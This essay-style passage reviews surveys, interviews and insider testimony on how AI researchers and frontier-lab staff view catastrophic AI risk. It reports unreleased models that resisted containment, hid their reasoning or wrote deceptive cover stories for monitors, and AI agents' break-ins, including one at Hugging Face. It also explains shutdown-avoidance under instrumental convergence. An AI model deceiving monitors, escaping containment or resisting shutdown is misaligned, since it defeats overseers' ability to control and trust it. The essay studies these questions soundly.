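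Signing was somewhat riskier for individual employees. Nearly a quarter of the first signatories withheld their names, which suggests that some expected trouble from an employer, a future employer or the public. A signature from someone at Google or Meta may therefore be more informative than one from Anthropic. Some of the comments also go against the speaker's professional interest. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, for example, said he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, but "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

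Schulman gave a reason for signing that holds even if signing demanded little of the signers. He thought the letter would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. A researcher who is privately worried may assume that people at rival companies are not, and so see no point in proposing a joint slowdown to them. Now each chief scientist on the list knows that several of the others have accepted the same words, and that they know he has too. Schulman also wanted the companies to begin designing the coordination mechanisms themselves, without waiting for the government. That would take staff away from other work and require the companies to show competitors some of what they are training, so it would be much better evidence of concern than a signature.

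## Surveys and interviews of AI researchers

Several teams have surveyed or interviewed AI researchers about catastrophic risk. An open letter shows only what its signatories think, whereas survey organisers choose whom to ask and can include people who would never sign a letter. But most respondents work at universities, so the results are better evidence about the field that frontier developers recruit from than about the developers themselves.

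### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs the best-known series of surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports two rounds. In the summer of 2022 the group wrote to researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 took part, a response rate of 17 per cent. In October 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at any of six leading venues, and offered $50 for completing a survey that took about 15 minutes. 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15 per cent.

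The 2023 survey asked every respondent to imagine that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 per cent probability among five outcomes for humanity. The worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was given a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 9 per cent. Each respondent also received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. The first asked how likely it is that progress in AI will wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16 per cent. The second asked how likely it is that human inability to control advanced AI will cause the same outcome, and the median was 10 per cent. The third asked the first question again but limited it to the next 100 years, and the median was 5 per cent. The 2022 survey included only the first two of these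 direct questions, and their medians were also 5 and 10 per cent.

In 2023, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. A small chance of extinction is compatible with a large chance of great benefit.

Another set of questions better measures whether researchers see the need for safe AI. The questions opened with a warning from Stuart Russell, a professor who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, that a highly advanced system will do "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". This is the problem of the fake sorting function on a larger scale. In 2023, 54 per cent of respondents called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it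 was more valuable to work on today than other problems. Seventy per cent wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, up from 49 per cent in 2016. Yet 55 per cent thought that people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Many researchers seem to agree that somebody should work on safety, but don't see it as urgent to do so themselves.

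It is unclear how many of these people build frontier systems. Grace and colleagues compared a sample of respondents with a sample of non-respondents, and the share working in industry was 61 per cent as large among the respondents. "Industry" also includes far more companies than the few at the frontier. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, says that the 2023 industry respondents, analysed separately, also gave a median of at least 5 per cent.

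These answers are now more than three years old, and opinion in the field can move quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the year by which respondents saw a 50 per cent chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but in late 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* on a different survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, only 35 per cent of AI Impacts' respondents had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may well have shifted towards caution, but the questions differed, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure the shift.

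### Dietterich's objection and the effect of wording

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He thought many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines will one day be able to outperform people at every task. Not every researcher accepts that assumption, and Dietterich thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and he wanted funders to pay for one.

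His complaint about the assumption is fair for the question with five outcomes. But the three direct questions don't include that assumption, and their medians were just as high or higher, so the assumption can't have produced the 5 per cent.

His doubt about careful analysis has more support in the data. When respondents divided 100 per cent among five possibilities, they gave a mean of 9 per cent to all extremely bad outcomes together. When a random half of them considered extinction or disempowerment on its own, the mean was 16 per cent. Extinction through losing control of AI also can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way. Yet people asked about losing control gave a median twice as high as those asked the general question, perhaps because a definite cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

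An experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues discuss, found a much larger effect. College graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were almost a million times lower after they had seen the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning. If this also happens to AI researchers, those who typed "5 per cent" may have meant something far smaller. AI Impacts replies that anyone who meant a ten-thousandth of a per cent would more naturally have typed 0 or 1 than 5, and that many respondents gave 10 per cent or more. This is reasonable, but the estimates still depend heavily on the question. That makes them poor evidence of how large the danger is, though they are good evidence that a large part of the field does not dismiss it.

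Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that the survey's extinction question didn't specify how extinction would happen, and he feared that such talk distracts from harms that are already occurring. Grace told Scientific American that at least one survey should cover whether researchers think existential risk is a concern. She is right, but van Erven's first objection still matters because respondents can give a percentage without having considered how extinction would happen.

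Surveys also differ in what they count as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They thought 18 of the risks each had a more than 10 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. The study's definition of catastrophe includes a financial loss of over $100 billion, which several hurricanes have caused, so these figures are less alarming than they look next to those from AI Impacts. The result shows widespread concern about AI, but we can't read it as a forecast of anything like extinction.

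### Who answers a survey?

With a response rate of 15 per cent, the results could differ a lot from the views of everyone on the mailing list. In 2023, 58 per cent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. If only 20 per cent of non-respondents would have said the same, the share for the whole list would be about 26 per cent, and the median estimate would be below 5 per cent.

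AI Impacts has good evidence that its survey result was not caused by worried researchers being more likely to take part. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Only about 10 per cent of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought little or very little about the subject, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment was still 5 per cent.

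It is harder to rule out that sceptics chose not to take part. In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. If all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, the share of people giving at least 5 per cent would fall from 58 to about 49 per cent, and the median would drop somewhat below 5 per cent. Even under that extreme assumption, the results would be much the same. But thousands of others never opened the survey. In 2024 AI Impacts provided a link where people who declined could explain why. Only 12 used it, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

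Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to take the survey because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that the survey would miss busy senior people. She was partly right, as researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely to respond as the average. However, seniority made little difference to the answers of those who responded.

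Self-selected respondents can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes the audience at a Harvard University event, who answered nearly the same question as AI Impacts' respondents. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers' mean. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced between the two surveys, but much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend.

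### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, criticise the AI Impacts survey more broadly. They work at University College London, where they study science and technology as social activities. They argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats those researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain they are and leaves no room for other ways of seeing the risk. In summer 2024 the team ran its own survey, which included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

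They invited 99,516 authors of AI papers on a preprint site and analysed 4,260 responses. They put the response rate at 7.6 per cent, while AI Impacts puts it at 4 per cent and criticises the survey for that. Both figures are correct, because the higher one includes everyone who started the survey and the lower one only the responses analysed.

Existential risk was the main worry in only 3.4 per cent of the answers. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse with 9.9 and misinformation with 8.8. The team concludes from this that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. The phrase "normal technology" comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who have long argued against expecting superintelligence.

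The result is consistent with the AI Impacts median. Someone who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. AI Impacts' respondents ranked false information highest among 11 scenarios, with 86 per cent calling it a substantial or extreme concern. An open question about a single worry also doesn't distinguish people whose second-greatest fear is extinction from people who think extinction is absurd.

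The low figure for existential risk also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0 per cent), "advanced AI" (2.0 per cent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 per cent) separately. Together with existential risk, these come to 10.4 per cent, about the same as malicious use. The true total is probably a little lower, because an answer could fall into up to three categories. In the same survey, 51 per cent agreed that AGI is inevitable. The survey did not define AGI, but that result is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that most researchers expect nothing out of the ordinary.

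O'Donovan and colleagues also found that 9 per cent of respondents thought the risks outweighed the benefits, while 87 per cent thought the benefits were greater or about equal. Of the respondents, 77 per cent worked at universities or research organisations and 23 per cent in industry or government. As with AI Impacts, we can't tell from this breakdown how many train frontier models.

### How many know the arguments?

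People can give a probability or name a worry without knowing much about the arguments for it, so Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, also asked researchers how well they knew some of the underlying ideas. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

Severin Field emailed about 1,090 people and got 111 answers, a response rate of 10 per cent. Most of them had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He added about 100 doctoral students, some LinkedIn contacts and the researchers of a safety fellowship in Cambridge. Academics made up 66 per cent of the respondents, people in industry 16 per cent and safety researchers 9 per cent. These percentages fit a total of 86 people rather than 111, presumably because some dropped out before the question about their work. That would mean about 14 people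 from industry and eight safety researchers. Fourteen people are too few to tell us much about industry, and some or all of them may work far from the frontier.

Seventy-seven per cent of respondents agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (the abstract has 78), but 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The two figures add up to 120, so at least 20 per cent must have agreed with both statements. Respondents could agree with the first statement without expecting a catastrophe, just as an engineer can think that bridge builders should be concerned about earthquakes without expecting one.

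Field's most striking question was about instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent agents will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals whatever their final goals are. For example, neither an AI that runs a power grid nor one that proves theorems can do its job if someone switches it off, and both could do more with extra computing power. Each has a reason to avoid shutdown and acquire resources, even if nobody gave it those goals. This idea is one of the main reasons to think that a capable AI with the wrong goal would resist correction.

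Sixty-three per cent of respondents knew the term at most by name. The abstract makes the result sound worse, because it says that only 21 per cent had heard of it. Respondents had chosen from five answers:

1. never heard of it
2. heard of it
3. know a little
4. know a fair amount
5. know it well

The 63 per cent chose one of the first two answers, and the 21 per cent who chose one of the last two knew the idea at least fairly well. The remaining 16 per cent knew a little about it, so at least 37 per cent had heard of it.

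Respondents may know an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. And 43 per cent knew "empirical risk minimization" at most by name. This is the textbook term for fitting a model by minimizing its average error on the training data, which many of them probably do in their work. Unfamiliar terminology is a weaker explanation for the 33 per cent who knew "the AI alignment problem" at most by name, because this is the ordinary name of the subject.

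### Interviews with frontier researchers

Frontier staff are easier to identify in interviews from August and September 2025. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, and four had previously worked at a frontier company. Nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits.

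The interviews were about AI that does AI research, a prospect that also led to *Pacing the Frontier* a year later. At the extreme, this would become an "intelligence explosion", much like the "hard takeoff" that Goertzel doubted. Twenty of the 25 interviewees called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other AI danger worse. In 17 interviews, people feared that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or control it.

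All the participants at frontier companies had thought about these scenarios and reported discussing them regularly with colleagues. One was impressed that leaders "talk openly" about the worries and bring them up unprompted. Academics had often given the scenarios little thought. One doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all, and another said that anyone who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor in China described companies there as focused on applications and making money.

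This is the best evidence so far that people at frontier companies are more than just aware of the danger. It also goes against the idea, which O'Donovan and colleagues take from the sociology of technology, that the people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than those one step removed. Their own respondents were mostly academics, so few can have been close to the frontier.

Several things could explain the gap between companies and universities. Company researchers said they had watched repeated predictions of failure turn out false. Some participants pointed out that strong believers in the technology leave universities to join the companies. More sceptical participants said that companies exaggerate what their systems can do because they depend on investors. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and they remember decades of broken promises about AI. These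 factors would produce the same gap whether or not an intelligence explosion is likely, so the gap is not evidence for either side.

The 20 out of 25 also cannot be generalised to all AI researchers. The team found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through workshops on related topics, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts, including a safety training programme. People who had never thought about the subject were unlikely to be invited or to accept. Field alone developed the themes, and Anthropic's model Claude sorted the participants for the charts. Some of the counts are hard to reconcile. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies to increasingly keep such AI systems for their own or governments' use, but according to the main text, half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question expected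 this.

Participants who took the danger seriously did not necessarily want limits. They were split over "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One frontier researcher thought that a ban at any threshold in the near future might mean "actively harming ourselves" by blocking progress. Another said it would be a nightmare to verify that everyone was following the rules. Almost all favoured transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its research, which would restrict a company much less than having to stop.

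The table compares the sizes of the studies and what we know about where their respondents work.

| Study | Invited | Answered | Employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 round | about 4,300 | 738 | Authors at two leading conferences |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 round | 18,459 | 2,778 | Industry under-represented |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 99,516 | 4,260 | 23% industry or government |
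| Field | about 1,090 | 111 | 16% industry |
| Field and colleagues | 182 | 25 | 7 current and 4 former frontier staff |

None of these studies drew a random sample of frontier developers' staff, although a whistleblower group has surveyed people at the companies directly.

### Ignorance or informed disagreement?

Researchers who are not worried about AI may never have encountered the arguments that it is dangerous, or they may know the arguments and reject a premise. Rejecting a premise is an expert judgement that could be right, but the lack of worry of someone who hasn't encountered the arguments is no evidence about the danger, and a good explanation might change their mind. Field suspects that ignorance of the arguments explains more of the scepticism than disagreement with them does.

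His respondents' beliefs formed two clusters. People with the "tool" view tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. They wanted AGI sooner and knew fewer of the safety terms. People with the "agent" view expected AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they wanted researchers to be concerned. One of the safety terms was scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising an AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Of the people who knew it at least fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

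This finding fits two explanations equally well. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read the safety literature, while those who find the idea implausible soon stop reading. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks was also weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief.

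Even this weak correlation may come mostly from the eight safety researchers. Nearly all safety researchers know the terms and worry about the risks, since both come with the job. When a small group differs from everyone else in two respects, it creates a correlation of

*r* = *p*(1 − *p*) × *d*₁ × *d*₂ / (*s*₁ × *s*₂)

even if the two things are unrelated within each group. Here *p* is the small group's share of the sample, *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the differences between the two groups' averages, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations in the whole sample. The safety researchers' share was about 0.09. On a five-point scale, their agreement that people overstate the risks was about 1.7 points lower than everyone else's. Suppose that they averaged 3.5 on the familiarity scale, which runs from 0 to 4. The published percentages then imply that they were about 2.4 points above the others. With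 standard deviations of about 1.3 for familiarity and 1.2 for the belief, *r* comes to about −0.2. So it is possible that among the other respondents there was hardly any connection between knowing the term and worrying.

Field also included a small experiment, which can separate cause from effect better than a correlation can. He randomly gave each respondent one of four passages: a piece by Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies, a vivid scenario by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, for comparison, a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. If ignorance were the main cause of low concern, the passages about danger should have raised concern more than the article did. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the different passages had similar effects. This counts slightly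 against ignorance being the main cause. However, only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage, and people can learn only a little from a few minutes with an excerpt.

Some of Field's respondents clearly understood the passage they disliked. One objected to extending trend lines into the future, pointing out that Moore's law, the regular shrinking of transistors, would eventually imply transistors smaller than physics allows. The objection may fail for AI, but it addresses a specific step in the argument.

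Other sceptics have explained their disagreement at length, including Goertzel in 2010 and Barnett and colleagues in 2025. Kapoor, Narayanan and the AI governance researcher Rishi Bommasani did so more recently in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026). They accept much of what worried researchers believe, calling AI transformative, expecting its abilities to keep improving quickly, and taking the automation of AI research seriously. But they reject the conclusion that this will lead to a superintelligence that remakes the world.

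They give two main reasons. A more capable model changes little until people and organisations change how they work, so the speed of that adjustment matters more than the speed of technical progress. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended tasks. They propose reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

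Some of the interviews support the second reason. Fifteen of the 25 participants distinguished between carrying out research and coming up with good ideas for it, and often expected the latter to be harder to automate. A doctoral student said that nobody can tell in advance which idea will transform a field. A research direction that may take years to produce results has no equivalent of the test that can show within seconds whether a program works.

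The first reason, slow adoption, is weaker for automated AI research, where it matters most. Hospitals and ministries may take a decade to reorganise around a new technology, but an AI company can use a model for its own research without waiting for them. Slow adoption elsewhere would then limit the company's revenue more than its next model. For automated AI research, Kapoor and his co-authors therefore have to rely mostly on the gap in open-ended tasks, or on some other limit such as computing power, which came up in 11 of the interviews. A frontier researcher in the study by Field and colleagues expected the gap to close, arguing that human time will no longer hold back progress once a model can judge its own answers.

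A researcher at a large technology company suggested testing this by measuring how well models evaluate research ideas in fields whose papers they have not trained on. Steady improvement would make an intelligence explosion more plausible to that researcher, and it would weaken the sceptics' best argument.

A question about the probability of extinction cannot distinguish sceptics of this kind from people who have never heard the argument, because both might answer 1 per cent. Survey designers could tell them apart by also asking which step of the argument respondents reject, and why.

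## Testimony from staff who speak out, resign or are dismissed

People who have worked at a frontier developer can describe what surveys rarely capture, such as how their colleagues talk about the danger among themselves. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, did this when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In seven posts on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives".

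His account is unusually useful because he described a different failure at each company. In the main passage, quoted in Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*, he wrote that at OpenAI "many have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that at Anthropic "the stakes are well-understood", but staff believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they race to build the technology first.

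### Two different failures

If Coxon is right, many people at OpenAI do not believe in the stakes. They have certainly heard of the problem, and he did not accuse them of not knowing the arguments. Someone can know an argument well without being much affected by it, as Yudkowsky later said of his younger self. A company full of such people might hire safety researchers and write sensible policies, but still compromise on safety whenever it required a large sacrifice.

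The charge against Anthropic's staff is that they believe AI is dangerous but are unwilling to give up their place in the race. This is harder to judge, because people who think a less careful rival would otherwise win may expect that dropping out would make things worse. Their racing therefore doesn't show that they have misunderstood the danger.

A frightening incident or a good explanation might persuade someone who has not understood the stakes, but it would do little for people who already accept them and need some assurance that their rivals will stop too. Coxon mostly suggested ways to provide that assurance. He thought the recent break-ins by AI agents had made agreements between American companies more feasible, and that preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

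Coxon is one of the few people who have worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he worked among the people who make models more capable, whose opinions outsiders seldom hear. But he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and his knowledge of OpenAI dated from the spring, before the July break-ins and the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which 394 OpenAI employees eventually signed. Some of his former colleagues may have come to understand the stakes after he left.

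Coxon also did not accuse Anthropic of any particular breach. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared that it would, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* similarly reports that he considered the safety work real but inadequate to the pressure on it. Axios' headline called him a whistleblower, which usually means someone who reveals hidden wrongdoing, but he was objecting to a strategy that Anthropic pursues openly.

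### Replies from colleagues

Several people still at Anthropic backed him within a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

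Hubinger's estimate runs to 2036, a longer period than Coxon described. Coxon had written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", which was about four years away. Much of the risk Hubinger has in mind may come after 2030.

The remark about the plan is more informative than the percentage. Hubinger, who is responsible for much of the work, thinks Anthropic does not yet have a plan that would meet the need for safe AI, and in that sense does not yet understand the need. The remark also reflects badly on his own team. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) asked whether producing the plan wasn't his job. People seldom invent admissions that embarrass them, so this one is easier to believe than a general warning.

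Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years. He said the companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. He thinks nobody can yet align such systems reliably and that existing methods only "nudge AIs towards better behavior".

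Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If this is true, concern is greatest among the people closest to decisions to order or stop a training run. Senior staff may be more worried because they know more. But many senior staff at Anthropic probably joined early, when worry about AI was one of the main reasons to choose a small new company, so the pattern may reflect whom Anthropic first attracted.

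Zeteo collected similar replies from others. Anna Wang, who worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone on the planet. Both were describing their colleagues, and people tend to know best the colleagues who share their interests. Turner's job was to work out how to prevent such a catastrophe, so he presumably spent much of his time with others who feared one.

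According to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets. Some of its staff replied. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, wrote that "this is a time that calls for extreme caution", and two safety employees said in a personal capacity that the companies should slow down. Jason Wolfe, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, did not know how likely literal extinction was, but called the current pace "frankly terrifying" and thought humanity would need a lot of luck. These employees plainly understand the stakes, but their replies don't settle whether Coxon was right about many of their colleagues.

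Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favour of pacing AI development, which he said "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". paddo concludes that the two men never disagreed about the danger, only about "who gets to hold the wheel". That is a little too cynical, since they could also disagree about whether one company stopping alone would do any good. But Amodei's reply does fit Coxon's description of Anthropic as a company whose people accept the stakes and keep building.

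### What a resignation proves

Coxon left Anthropic two months before his first shares would have vested and become his to keep. He could have waited until November and published the same posts as a shareholder. Giving up the shares makes it very hard to believe that he was only trying to promote the company. Fortune (2026) praised him for "putting his money where his mouth is". He still owns shares in OpenAI, but someone who wanted to raise their price would be unlikely to announce that many people at OpenAI fail to grasp what they are building.

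His colleagues gave up less. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1 per cent better chance of survival. He may well mean it, but he has not had to make that trade. Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, and within a week their chief executive had said much the same thing.

A sincere resignation can also be very weak evidence about a company. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril" from "a whole series of interconnected crises". Gizmodo noted that he did not name the crises and that he referred readers to a book about "CosmoErotic Humanism". His letter doesn't help us judge whether the people at Anthropic understand the need for safe AI.

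Staff who speak out can be sincere and still be wrong. The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport gives an example in his critical reply to Coxon and Hubinger (Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*). In 2023 he heard of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was just months away from runaway self-improvement. The engineer was wrong, despite having inside knowledge.

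The security researcher Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous" and blames the atmosphere in which he worked. This criticism is partly reasonable, because colleagues who read the same documents and hear the same arguments do not form their opinions independently. Agreement among ten of them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among ten strangers. But a true belief would spread through an office in the same way as a false one, so the atmosphere at Anthropic is no reason to think this belief is false.

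Public attention has the same weakness. Coxon's first post had more than 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes much of the difference to timing, since most Americans had turned against new data centres by September 2026. It also points out that warnings can gain credibility because people keep repeating them, whether or not they are true.

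The physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) argues in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* that each step in a prediction of extinction needs its own argument: that AI will have dangerous capabilities by 2030, that someone will deploy those capabilities, that they will defeat every safeguard and that they will then eliminate humanity. Researchers at the companies know more than anyone else about the early steps, because they see the models first and know how often attempts to control them fail, but their jobs give them no special knowledge of whether an uncontrolled AI could kill everyone. Hubinger's statement that there is no plan therefore deserves more weight than his 10 per cent estimate.

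### Doubts about unreleased models

In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. These models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning altogether, or wrote a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

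The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Staff were also debating whether to use future frontier models only inside the company and not release them to the public.

Much of this testimony is about how the models behave, which insiders are well placed to know. We know far less about how many employees share the doubts. Even if every source worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, two or three dozen people would be well under 1 per cent of the companies' combined staff. A reporter who asks about safety will also mostly hear from people who are worried about it.

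Multiple employees also said that executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks were, and some researchers feared that executives would choose profits over safety. This is hard to reconcile with Marks's finding that the most senior people were the most concerned. Marks may have been thinking of senior researchers, while the employees were thinking of the people who run the business. Or executives may be as worried as their staff but act on it less, and employees who see only their decisions could mistake this for being out of touch.

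Neither company denied the account in the responses that Mills reports. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson gave the example of delays to a recent model's pretraining that allowed time for more security. This kind of sacrifice would show understanding in the strongest sense, but how much it shows depends on how long the delays were and what the company gave up.

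### Departures and dismissals at OpenAI

By then, OpenAI's safety staff had been complaining in public for more than two years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its team for aligning superintelligence, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which is roughly what one would expect if many of his colleagues had not understood the stakes. The next month, current and former employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full. They wanted a way to raise concerns anonymously with a company's board, with regulators and with an independent organisation. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed out that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline".

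On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluation group OpenAI had brought in. Wang had co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had also coined the term "pacing", which the July letter made popular.

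OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that the three safety researchers it dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). On 9 October, the company cited a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the information was.

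Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in posts on X and in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They said they had acted within the working norms of the time. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and according to the letter he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

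Both accounts could be largely true. The three may have broken a written OpenAI rule by doing what their managers had until then allowed. The letter complains of something like this, saying that "conduct that was considered normal last month" had become grounds for sudden dismissal. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI was enforcing reasonable secrecy or getting rid of awkward employees. It would help to know what METR and the other companies received, and whether anyone at OpenAI had approved sharing it.

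The letter is also some evidence in OpenAI's favour. The researchers wrote that until their dismissal staff could disagree openly, and that the company encouraged staff to draw on independent safety organisations. They had little reason to flatter the company that had just dismissed them. OpenAI seems to have tolerated and even supported serious concern about safety, at least among the staff who worked on it. But Korbak and colleagues worried that those still at OpenAI were now afraid to speak. If so, we will learn less from them in future.

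### Who stays silent

Several things keep employees from speaking out. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign away their right to criticise it or risk losing vested shares that could be worth millions of dollars. It dropped this condition after press reports. Ordinary confidentiality agreements still cover most of the details that would let an outsider check a warning. When Miles Brundage, a senior policy researcher, left OpenAI later in 2024, he cited limits on what he could publish as one of his reasons.

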